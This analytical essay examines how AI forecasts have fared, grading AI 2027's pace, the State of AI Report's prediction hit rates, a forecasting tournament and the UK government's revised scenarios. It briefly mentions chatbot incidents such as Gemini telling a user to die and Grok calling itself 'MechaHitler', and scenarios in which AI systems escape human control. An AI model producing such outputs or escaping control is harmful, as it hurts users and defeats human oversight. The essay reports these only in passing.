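Critics pointed out that the question asks for a share of people, and that an expert's answer depends on two things: how likely the expert thinks rapid progress is, and how the panel would vote in each case. If the score is the squared error, the best answer is the average share the expert expects. Experts with very different beliefs can therefore give almost the same answer:

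| Expert's own chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | 0% | 22.5% |
| 10% | 90% | 15% | 22.5% |
| 0% | – | 23% | 23% |

The chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice is a different number again. An expert who is sure that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid", and that a larger share will choose another option, would put that chance at zero. Panelists may have confused these questions, and at least one superforecaster who answered the survey later admitted doing so. The answers therefore can't be converted into probabilities.

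By 2 December 2025, about three weeks after publication, the institute had changed the wording. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The researchers defended the question itself, saying that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true and that a vote gives a result to score the forecasts against. They argued that their main findings also rested on other evidence.

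A second criticism was that the "best matching" scenario could still be inaccurate. Panelists had to choose one of the three descriptions, so a world with no progress would count as slow. Yet the slow description includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, which one critic considered very unlikely by 2030. One of the researchers replied that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Readers who disagree that much about the starting point can give the same answer while expecting very different things.

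*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys and suggests that surveying the same panel repeatedly may help separate real changes of opinion from noise. But repetition won't fix an ambiguous question, because people can misread it the same way each time.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used the same three scenarios in a later survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, but asked for the probability that a panel of experts would judge each one the best match. The answers had to add up to 100%. On average, economists gave 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid, while superforecasters gave rapid progress 12.6%. These figures are probabilities, but they are still about a panel's judgement. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also asked its own panel when a rapid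 scenario would arrive, which avoids the problem of vote shares.

Karger and colleagues also asked what would happen to the economy in each scenario. The median economist expected annual growth in the years to 2030 of 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. The average of these figures, weighted by the average probability given to each scenario, is 2.5%, which matches the median economist's overall forecast. Medians don't have to average out like this, but a large gap would have suggested that the economists weren't using the scenarios when they made their overall forecasts.

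### When an unlikely scenario is still useful

Scenario planners reply that a scenario doesn't need to be likely to be useful, because its purpose is to expose blind spots and test plans, and they are often right. The story about the hospital has a 0.4% chance, but a hospital that learns from it to run its wards for two days without a network is also ready for a break-in in October, or one by ordinary criminals. The value of preparing depends on the combined probability of all the futures in which the preparation would help, which can be many times higher than the probability of the story.

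Readers can test this by removing one detail at a time and checking whether the conclusion still holds. The case for preparing the wards still holds without the month, the AI company or the pause in training. A plan to bring in extra staff in March depends on the month, so the chance that it helps is no higher than the chance of a break-in in March.

The planners' reply is weaker when scenarios call for opposite responses. If a ministry can afford either retraining for workers who lose their jobs or subsidies for firms that are slow to adopt AI, but not both, it needs at least a rough idea of which problem is more likely. The ministry can use the five British scenarios to see what each choice would lead to, but someone still has to estimate how likely each scenario is.

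## How have past scenarios and prediction lists fared?

AI scenarios and prediction lists have tended to get the direction of events right but miss on speed or details. The AI 2027 team found that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in its scenario, and the State of AI Report's compilers count 48% of their predictions since 2018 as correct. Both groups graded their own predictions, and other defensible ways of grading would raise either figure by almost 20 percentage points.

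### Measuring the pace of AI 2027

The scenario came out in April 2025 and described the rest of that year in enough detail to check. In February 2026 its team published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, which sums up the comparison with a pace multiplier: actual progress divided by the progress that the scenario described for the same period. In its simplest form:

Pace multiplier = (actual value − starting value) / (scenario's value − starting value)

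A result of 1 means actual progress matched the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means it was half as fast. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, so the formula gives 2.5/13, or 0.19.

Simple subtraction can mislead when something grows exponentially. Suppose a scenario has a company's revenue rising from $1 billion to $16 billion in a year, and actual revenue reaches $8 billion. The company gained $7 billion of the predicted $15 billion, a multiplier of 0.47, but completed three of the four predicted doublings, a multiplier of 0.75. Both calculations are valid, but a reader who sees only the multiplier can't tell which was used.

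| Measure | In the scenario | In reality | The team's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Surprisingly slow |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 (OpenAI) | Well behind |
| Computing power | Steep growth | Steep growth | Mostly on pace |
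| How much AI speeds up AI research | Growing | Growing from a lower base | Behind |

The team forecast revenue much more accurately than AI Digest's survey respondents, but it made its forecast a few months later and for one company instead of three.

The valuation grade was out of date within months. In comments on the blog Second Thoughts, co-author Eli Lifland said the team had put valuation at 44% of the scenario's pace in February, but that a few months later it was about on trend, close to the scenario's $1 trillion for April 2026. A private company's official valuation changes only when investors buy shares, so a grade made just before a funding round can be much lower than one made just after.

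The team judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace too, but some of these were easy. For example, the scenario describes a company with written rules for its model's behaviour, which the team acknowledges was already true at publication. A harder prediction was that AI systems in public use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. But in July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote had limited the prediction to unprompted incidents, and Grok's behaviour was only partly prompted, so the team did not settle on a grade.

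### One set of results, several averages

The 65% figure depends on how the team averaged its results. It graded 15 numerical predictions, seven of them about computing power. The mean of all 15 is 75% and the median is 84%. The team preferred to average within each category and then across categories, which gives between 58% and 66%, because it thought computing power is a weaker indicator of the pace of AI than other measures are.

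As an invented example, suppose all seven computing predictions scored 1. For the mean of all 15 to be 75%, the other eight would have to average 0.53. If there were five categories and the other four each averaged 0.53, weighting the categories equally would lower the result to about 62%. The team's choice seems reasonable, and it was hardly self-serving, since it lowered the team's own grade.

METR's time horizon at 80% success grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory in the team's April 2025 model, which led to a superhuman AI coder in March 2027. But the graph that the team had shared contained an error and showed faster growth than the model did. Measured against the graph, the same METR data give a multiplier of 0.66. The 1.04 figure is a fair grade for the model, but 0.66 is the relevant grade for people who relied on the graph, because the forecast they saw was too fast.

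The lowest grade was 17%, for how much AI speeds up AI research. Kokotajlo explained on Second Thoughts that the team had since decided AI was helping less in early 2025 than it had believed at the time. Suppose forecasters think that AI makes research 10% faster today and will make it 20% faster in a year. A year later, they estimate that the true figures were 2% at the start and 12% at the end. Measured from their original starting point, progress was only two points out of ten, a multiplier of 0.2. Measured from the corrected one, it was ten out of ten. They were right about the trend and wrong about the level. (Lifland's own comment calls the pace "17% slower", which would mean a grade of 83%. But he also describes the 17% as low, so Kokotajlo's account is probably the right one.)

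Even an accurate grade can go out of date quickly. By April 2026 the AI Futures Project, the team's organisation, was reporting that AI coding agents had progressed faster than it had expected over the previous three to five months.

### What other graders found

*Checking in on AI-2027*, which a reader posted in October 2025, concluded that the scenario's predictions for August had come true in September. The main evidence was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September. It scored 82% on SWE-bench Verified and 62% on a test of computer use. The scenario had predicted 85% and 65%.

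Commenters disputed both scores. The model reached 82% by making several attempts at each problem, with another system picking the best one. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.1, the reader cited 80% where the AI 2027 team used 74.5%. Starting from 72%, the reader's figure gives a pace multiplier of 0.62, and the team's gives 0.19.

The computer-use score came from OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark that the scenario had named. There is no simple way to convert scores between the two versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 28% on the original and 36% on the corrected version, but OpenAI's Operator fell from 38% to 31%.

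A one-month delay was also larger than it sounds, because the scenario was only about four months old in August. Taking five months to make four months' progress is a pace of 0.8. One commenter compared the monthly gains on SWE-bench Verified and found progress at least a third slower than in the scenario, which is a pace of 0.67 at most, almost the same as the team's overall grade. The reader and the team therefore disagreed less about what had happened than "one month behind" and "65%" suggest.

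The *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent project by someone who works on AI, follows 53 predictions from the scenario. In April 2026 its creator listed 14 as confirmed, three as ahead, ten as on track, four as behind, 13 as "emerging" and nine as not yet testable. The creator counted 27 of the 53, or 51%, as on track or better. Leaving out the 22 that were emerging or not yet testable would give 27 of 31, or 87%. An event that is "on track" has not happened yet, and counting only confirmed predictions gives 26%.

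The tracker's creator found that security risks were arriving earlier than the scenario described, although most of the scenario's predictions about AI abilities were running late. In April, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws on its own. The creator matched this to an ability that the scenario's AI gets in early 2027. A single multiplier for the whole scenario hides this difference, which matters a lot to anyone responsible for computer security.

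FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting group, had studied the team's models before publication and predicted slower progress than the team did. A year later, one of its forecasters wrote that many of the scenario's specific predictions looked "scarily close" to reality.

### The scenario's figures for the end of 2026

In August 2026 the team raised its grade to between 70% and 90%, with about 75% as Kokotajlo's working figure, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. But it also stopped grading the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor result on SWE-bench Verified, and the computing predictions for late 2025, when computing power was mostly on pace. Dropping the benchmark predictions probably raised the average and dropping the computing predictions probably lowered it, so the rise from 65% to 75% doesn't cleanly measure how much AI progress sped up.

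The team's largest numerical error was its forecast of public concern, which did not rise in the survey the team had chosen. The team now wonders whether it should have picked a different measure, since AI seems to be on people's minds much more than a year ago. That may well be true, but forecasters are more likely to question a measure when it shows they were wrong.

The scenario's biggest miss was its prediction that the Chinese government would start to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 and bring almost half of the country's AI computing power under one group. The team thought it would probably have heard if this had happened. The scenario also predicted that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind. Two published versions of the team's update call this "basically right", but they give different figures for the gap. The version on the AI Futures Project's blog cites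 an analysis that shows a gap of about seven months, while the other gives about four. Both figures are fairly close to six, but the team had not said in advance how close would count as right.

For the end of 2026, the February review listed three figures from the scenario and a fourth from the model behind it:

| Measure | AI 2027 for the end of 2026 | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $55 billion | $81 billion (Anthropic, end of October) |
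| Leading company's valuation | $2.5 trillion | $1–1.4 trillion (Anthropic's stock market listing, November) |
| AI's speed-up of AI research | 1.9 times | Uncertain, perhaps below 1.9 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | About three working weeks | 3 hours 6 minutes (METR, May) |

Revenue reached the scenario's figure months early. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $47 billion in May and over $65 billion by the end of July, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* (2026). It was $81 billion in October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*.

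Anthropic counts sales through partners in full, and 48% of its revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026). But the partners would have to keep more than two-thirds of that money to bring $81 billion down to $55 billion. The choice of company matters more than how partner sales are counted. In February the team graded revenue using OpenAI, whose annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, slightly below the prediction with a month to go.

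AI 2027's valuation forecast looks like a miss. The price range for Anthropic's shares implied a value of about $1 trillion, or $1.4 trillion with options and other potential shares included, according to El Cronista's *Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Even the higher figure would have to rise by almost 80% to reach $2.5 trillion, and one of the scenario's authors later noted on Second Thoughts that it shows $3 trillion for December. AI 2027 therefore underestimated the leading company's sales growth and overestimated what investors would pay for those sales.

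The research speed-up is much harder to check, because nobody can observe how fast the same company would have progressed without AI. Estimates of how much AI speeds up coding ranged from 1.04 times, the low end of a METR study, to 4 times, the average answer in a survey of Anthropic staff. METR thought its figure was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2 times.

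But coding is only part of AI research. If it takes up a share *c* of researchers' time and AI makes it *s* times faster, the overall speed-up is:

1 / ((1 − c) + c/s)

If coding takes 40% of research time, doubling its speed makes research 1.25 times faster, and quadrupling it makes research 1.43 times faster. Even instant coding would make research only 1.67 times faster, so the scenario's 1.9 would require AI to help with other work too, such as designing experiments. The formula slightly underestimates the speed-up, because researchers would probably choose projects that need more coding once coding became faster. METR's November estimate that the pace at Anthropic had doubled would fit a speed-up of 1.9, but some of that acceleration probably came from higher spending. The evidence isn't good enough to say whether the prediction came true.

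The time horizon is almost certainly behind the prediction. To reach three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of December, it would have to double about every six weeks from METR's May figure. METR's test can't measure horizons that long, so the year will probably end without an official result.

Some of the story's other claims about 2026 will be easy to check in January, such as that the stock market rises 30% during the year and that 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

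### A scenario written in 2021

*What 2026 looks like* has a much better reputation than most five-year predictions. Kokotajlo wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT's release, and *AI 2027* credits it with predicting models that reason step by step in words, the use of more computing power when a model answers, sweeping export controls on AI chips, and training runs that cost $100 million. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a co-author of *AI 2027*, says that someone who missed the publication date could take the 2021 post for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the following four years.

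These are impressive successes, since few people in 2021 expected governments to treat AI chips as a strategic resource. But all four developments had arrived by the end of 2024, so they show that Kokotajlo predicted the first three years well and provide little evidence about his predictions for 2026, the year in the title. Kokotajlo himself gives the clearest assessment of those, acknowledging that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared in the 2021 scenario.

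The favourable verdicts also come from the author and a colleague, in material introducing their next scenario. *AI 2027* says that the earlier post "got many things wrong" but does not list them next to the successes. Without a full list of claims, readers can't calculate a hit rate or tell whether the four successes were typical.

### The State of AI Report's 69 predictions

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has the kind of full list that *What 2026 looks like* lacks. Every edition since 2018 has ended with up to ten predictions for the next 12 months. By the 2026 edition, the State of AI Report (2026) had graded 69 of them: 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. A partial is a prediction that was right in direction but failed a specific condition. The compilers publish one hit rate that counts only full hits and another that gives partials half credit. This table adds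 a third, which counts partials as hits:

| Lists | Partials count as misses | Partials count half | Partials count as hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2024 (59 predictions) | 53% | 59% | 66% |
| 2025 (10 predictions) | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| All 69 | 48% | 57% | 67% |

The 2025 list had two hits, five partials and three misses. It is the worst list so far if partials count as misses, but better than average if they count as hits. The low number of hits could be bad luck. If each prediction had a 53% chance of being a hit, which was the hit rate of earlier lists, a list of ten would have two or fewer hits about 4% of the time. Across eight lists, the chance that at least one would do that badly is roughly one in four.

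One of the partials was graded before its outcome could be known. The compilers had predicted that opposition to data centres would sway some of the 2026 midterm elections. They recorded a partial before the elections took place because opposition had become a campaign issue and critics of data centres had won primaries. An annual report has to be published at some point, but this prediction still needs a grade after the November elections.

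The compilers publish a reason for each grade, so readers can challenge individual ones. Their State of AI Report scorecard includes several that look wrong:

- In 2021 they predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the best accuracy at the time, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The model they cite reached 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters. They counted this as a hit, although it failed both conditions.
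- In 2023 they predicted that an AI-generated song would enter the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100 or Spotify's Top Hits of 2024. They counted a hit because one song had "already" done this and another reached number 27 in Germany.
- Also in 2023, they predicted that a large AI company would acquire or build a company making chips to run AI models. The evidence for a hit is that Sam Altman was reportedly raising money and that cloud companies were designing their own chips. A note adds that the 2024 slides had broadened the wording to "acquires or builds", although the compilers say they never edit a prediction after publication.

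Some of the half credits are also odd. The compilers gave half credit for predicting an investigation into a media company's use of AI in the 2024 US election, commenting "Not yet, but there's still time." Their comment on their 2018 prediction that deep learning would continue to dominate begins with "Yes", but they gave the prediction only half credit because they weren't sure how to evaluate it.

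A stricter grader might change the image model and the chip company to partials, the song and the investigation to misses, and deep learning to a hit. The hit rate would then fall from 48% to 45%, or from 57% to 54% with half credit for partials. The debatable grades therefore affect the hit rate much less than how partials are counted.

Neither decision settles whether 48% is a good score. Someone who answered "no" to all 69 predictions would have been right 36 times under the strict rule, three more than the compilers. The compilers reply that most of their predictions are about unusual events, and that predicting nothing unusual would tell readers little. That is a fair defence, but judging it requires a probability for each event. A 48% hit rate would be excellent if informed people had given the events a 20% chance, and poor if they had given them a 60% chance. Ajeya Cotra avoided this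 problem in her list of ten tasks on Planned Obsolescence by giving each task a probability.

The open list for 2027 has no probabilities either. Most of its predictions name a fairly specific event, such as a rule from Visa or Mastercard on who is liable for purchases by AI agents. But one entry reads, in full, "AGI 2027," so the compilers will have to decide what it meant when they grade it.

### Are governments harder to predict?

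The State of AI Report says it is better at predicting technology and the people who build it than at predicting dealmakers and governments. Its own scores by topic, which cover the lists up to 2024 and give partly correct predictions half credit, don't clearly show this for governments. The six policy predictions scored 67%, above the 63% for research. The four geopolitical predictions scored only 38%, but turning one miss into a hit would raise that to 63%.

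The topic labels are also a poor guide to who had to act. Geopolitics includes a prediction that a Chinese laboratory would make a research breakthrough, which no government had to approve. A prediction about chips in the US–China trade war is under hardware. Grouping the predictions by whether they depended on a decision by a government or politician gives a different result:

| Group | Predictions | Score | Score for all the others |
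|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and geopolitics, lists to 2024 | 10 | 55% | 60% |
| Policy and geopolitics, all lists | 14 | 54% | 58% |
| Depended on a government or politician, all lists | 11 | 41% | 60% |

The last row supports the compilers' claim, but two more hits among the 11 would have closed the gap. The two actual hits were that regulators would investigate Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and that global AI governance would make little progress beyond voluntary commitments. The second was a prediction of no change, which is usually the easiest kind to get right. The grouping also involves judgement. Adding the prediction that Nvidia would fail to complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm, a deal then under investigation, raises 41% to 46%.

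In 2018 the compilers predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. This did not happen in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. A company that relied on the prediction for its 2019 plans would have acted too early, though the warning would have been useful in planning for the early 2020s.

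### Predictions that are hard to grade

The news site Transformer published nine predictions for 2026 in January. It gave no probabilities and few thresholds, but the evidence so far allows provisional grades for some of them:

| Prediction | Evidence by early December | Provisional grade |
|---|---|---|
| The AI bubble will deflate or pop | Anthropic was worth $965 billion in May and $1–1.4 trillion at its listing in November | Miss |
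| The crash will hurt much more than AI | There has been no general AI crash | Not tested |
| AI's effects will begin to show, and talk of a slowdown will end | Anthropic's annualised revenue rose about ninefold, and METR measured faster progress | Hit |
| Progressives will campaign against AI | Data centres became a campaign issue, and critics of them won primaries | Probably a hit |

The bubble prediction would look better if measured from October. Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). A fall of a quarter is a deflation by most standards, but investors still valued the company at far more than they had in May.

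Transformer's list also includes conflicting predictions. Its managing editor predicted that the bubble would deflate or burst, while its editor predicted that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI would "continue to soar". Both could come true if valuations rose and then fell, and a list with both is unlikely to be completely wrong about the market. It therefore helps to check who made each prediction before crediting the publication for either.

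Other predictions can't be scored without a rule, which Transformer didn't supply. It predicted that the AI industry's new political fundraising group would be less successful than it hoped, but most campaign groups are. It also predicted that "world models", AI systems with an internal picture of how their surroundings behave, would "be a thing". The government made Anthropic withdraw a model for two weeks that year, which fits the heading "A reckoning for Anthropic", but the company also had the largest stock market listing on record, which counts against it.

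The prediction about pop music is more specific than most of the political ones: Billie Eilish, Charli XCX or Sabrina Carpenter will release a song about AI making people's minds and relationships worse. But according to the heading, AI anxiety will "top the pop charts", so a song that only reached number 40 would fit the text but not the heading.

Graders who leave out vague predictions may also leave out important ones. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner expected AGI by 2027. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The grader warns that the most concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, so any scorecard favours numbers over strategic claims that may matter more.

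### How the British government revised its scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science did not try to predict which of its 2023 scenarios would come true, so it had no hit rate to report when it replaced them in June 2026. Instead, Annex C of the new report lists what it changed. The scores run from 1 to 5:

| 2026 scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | Access up from 1 to 2, adoption down from 2 to 1 |
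| Open Frontier | AI Wild West | Capability down from 3 to 1 |
| Augmented Growth | None (replaces Unpredictable Advanced AI) | New scenario |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Adoption up from 3 to 5 |
| Take-Off | AI on a Knife Edge | Security down from 4 to 1, cooperation down from 2 to 1 |

The Government Office for Science made most of these changes to correct the scenarios' logic, not in response to events. It raised adoption in Transformation Economy because AI could hardly replace workers on a large scale unless many firms used it, which was just as true in 2023. It lowered security in Take-Off partly because it had merged two scenarios that both involved AI systems escaping human control. The annex also mistakenly gives Slow Burn a score of 2 for access, while the scenario itself has 3.

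Open Frontier's lower capability score represents a slowdown from the progress of 2026, by which time AI was already far more capable than in 2023. Comparing the two scores directly would suggest that the office now expects weaker AI in 2030 than it did in 2023, which gets the direction of the change wrong.

The office came closest to judging the old scenarios when it replaced AI Disappoints with Slow Burn. It now considers AI unlikely to "conclusively disappoint" even if its highest capabilities take longer to arrive, because companies could still find new uses for existing systems. This suggests that the most pessimistic view of the technology in the 2023 set had become hard to defend within three years. But AI Disappoints had no probability attached, so nobody can tell whether the experts took it too seriously or reasonably included it as an unlikely outcome.

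## Does a one-year record show whom to believe about later years?

A one-year record is weak evidence of whom to believe about later years. In a large forecasting tournament, the people who were most accurate about the next three years had no distinctive view of humanity's long-term future. Early results help most when rival views predicted different results, but people who disagree strongly about AI in 2035 may expect much the same from it next year.

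### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on threats to humanity, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Over four months they made and debated forecasts, with incentives to be accurate and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether good short-term forecasters tend to hold particular beliefs about long-term risks.

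The tournament had 172 questions, and 38 of them had answers by mid-2025. Four of those were about AI test results. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI went on to achieve, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
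| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four AI questions, though they too thought each result was unlikely. They did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both fields, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate technology.

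Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a statistically insignificant difference. Individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, a no-change baseline and trend extrapolation, partly because many questions asked about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change baseline, but none that they beat trend extrapolation.

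The institute then compared participants' short-term accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The best short-term forecasters were about as divided over the long-term risks as everyone else.

### What the tournament leaves open

The tournament compared forecasters' short-term accuracy with their long-term beliefs, because nobody can yet measure accuracy about 2100. The people who were most accurate about 2025 may also prove most accurate about 2100. The result shows only that their short-term record currently gives no reason to prefer high or low estimates of risk.

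Luck could also hide a real connection. Thirty-eight questions measure skill imprecisely, and random error in a measurement pulls its correlation with anything else towards zero:

Observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √reliability

Reliability here is the share of the differences in measured accuracy that comes from lasting skill. If the true correlation between skill and concern about AI is 0.4, the observed correlation will be about 0.2 when reliability is 25% and about 0.13 when it is 10%. With 169 people, anything below about 0.15 is not statistically significant, so the second correlation would not be. The participants were also hard to tell apart because nearly all of them were good forecasters. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so a short record can probably screen out weak forecasters even if it can't rank strong ones.

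The horizon was about three years, and a one-year test would probably separate forecasters even less, since most quantities move less in one year than in three. The accuracy scores also combine different subjects, and being right about hydrogen doesn't show good judgement about AI. Even the four AI results are not fully independent tests, because the same improvement in language models drove all of them.

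The 2025 AI Digest survey was closer to the subject and lasted one year. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 with those who expected this later. On the five benchmarks, the first group had an average score of −0.014 and the second +0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 39% of the time.

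People with short timelines tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. This would have helped them on Cybench, where progress beat the median forecast, and hurt them on SWE-bench Verified, where it fell short. But Epoch AI points out that people with long timelines may still expect fast progress on benchmarks. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that transformative AI is decades away, differs from Eli Lifland of the AI 2027 team largely over how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards such AI. Two people who disagree about that could make identical forecasts for next year's scores.

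### When both sides expected the result

There is a good argument for using early results anyway. Nobody can check a forecast for 2035 until that year, but if a scenario gets its first year badly wrong, its writers have probably misunderstood something. Forecasters who always ignore early results can go on believing almost anything about the 2030s.

The usual reply is that most early results fit every view. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose a reader gives a 50% chance to a "fast" view, in which AI takes over its own development by 2030, and 50% to a "slow" view, in which that takes decades. After seeing a result, the reader should change the probability of the fast view to:

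P(fast | result) = P(fast) × P(result | fast) / [P(fast) × P(result | fast) + P(slow) × P(result | slow)]

These invented figures compare two questions about 2027:

| Result in 2027 | Chance if fast view is right | Chance if slow view is right | Fast view afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores keep rising at the usual rate | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| They don't | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| AI runs a major research project without human decisions | 60% | 15% | 80% |
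| It doesn't | 40% | 85% | 32% |

Another year of rising scores moves the reader from 50% to 53%. Reaching 90% would take 19 such results, even if each were independent. A stall in benchmark scores would be more informative, but it is unlikely under both views. The question about the research project scores about 11 times as high as the benchmark question on the value-of-information formula for choosing forecasting questions.

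The results of the tournament's AI questions favoured the experts over the other group. If the four results were independent, they would multiply the odds in favour of the experts' view of AI progress by about 65. If all four reflected the same surprise, the factor would be closer to 2.5, the ratio of the two groups' averages. The results are evidence about the speed of AI progress, not about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

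One of the tournament's questions for 2030 shows how lopsided a test can be. It asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would multiply the odds in the experts' favour by nine, but a no would multiply the superforecasters' odds by only 99/91, or about 1.09. If Bostrom doesn't affirm it, people who trusted the superforecasters will feel vindicated, although the experts also thought that was by far the most likely outcome.

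### Stretching a scenario to fit its first year

The AI 2027 authors used their scenario's early record to revise its dates. Having found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, they stretched the rest of the story to match:

New date = start + (scenario's date − start) / pace

The start is April 2025, or 2025.25, when they published. The scenario's "takeoff", from fully automated coding to superintelligence, runs through 2027. At a pace of 65%, its beginning moves to 2025.25 + 1.75/0.65 = 2027.9, and its end to 2025.25 + 2.75/0.65 = 2029.5. The table applies the same formula to other estimates of the pace, including the 70–90% range from August 2026:

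| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Early 2028 | Late 2029 |
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 |
| 90% | Early 2027 | Spring 2028 |

A small error in the pace shifts later dates more than earlier ones. Raising the pace from 65% to 75% brings the start of takeoff forward by about four months and the end by nearly seven.

The formula assumes that whatever slowed progress in 2025 will slow every later year by the same proportion. Nine months at 65% of the scenario's pace leaves the world about three months behind it. If the gap instead stayed at three months, takeoff would begin around April 2027 rather than late 2027. The first year's results are consistent with either a proportional or a fixed delay.

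A constant pace is hardest to assume for the takeoff itself, when AI speeds up its own development. The 65% figure comes from a period before that feedback had much effect, so it is little evidence of how strong the feedback will be. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff moved the forecast takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, but that corrects for a different problem.

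Neither Lifland nor Daniel Kokotajlo simply adopted those dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* gives Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation as 2029, followed by a takeoff of about a year, and Lifland's as the early 2030s, followed by a takeoff of about two years. In August, Kokotajlo moved his forecast for automated coding forward by one month because the estimated pace had risen to 75%. A change that small seems about right for evidence that depends so heavily on one assumption.

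### What moved the authors' dates

Kokotajlo's forecasts for AGI moved later, then earlier. The 2025 and January 2026 dates in this table come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The definition of AGI varied slightly, and the first date was for an "intelligence explosion".

| When | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 |
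| August 2025 | End of 2029 |
| November 2025 | Around 2030 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | About a year and a half earlier |

By November 2025, seven months of somewhat slow progress could justify adding a year or two to a median forecast for AGI, but they could not rule out 2027. That month, the AI critic Gary Marcus treated the later dates as almost settled. He wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in 2027 and that Kokotajlo now agreed it probably wouldn't arrive this decade. But Kokotajlo had said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", which leaves a fair chance of an earlier date.

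By April 2026 the AI Futures Project had moved its forecasts earlier, which it attributed mainly to METR's revised time-horizon measurements and to new models that kept up the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

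The group made a much bigger change in its latest update, on 10 November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This means roughly an AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. The update also puts the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

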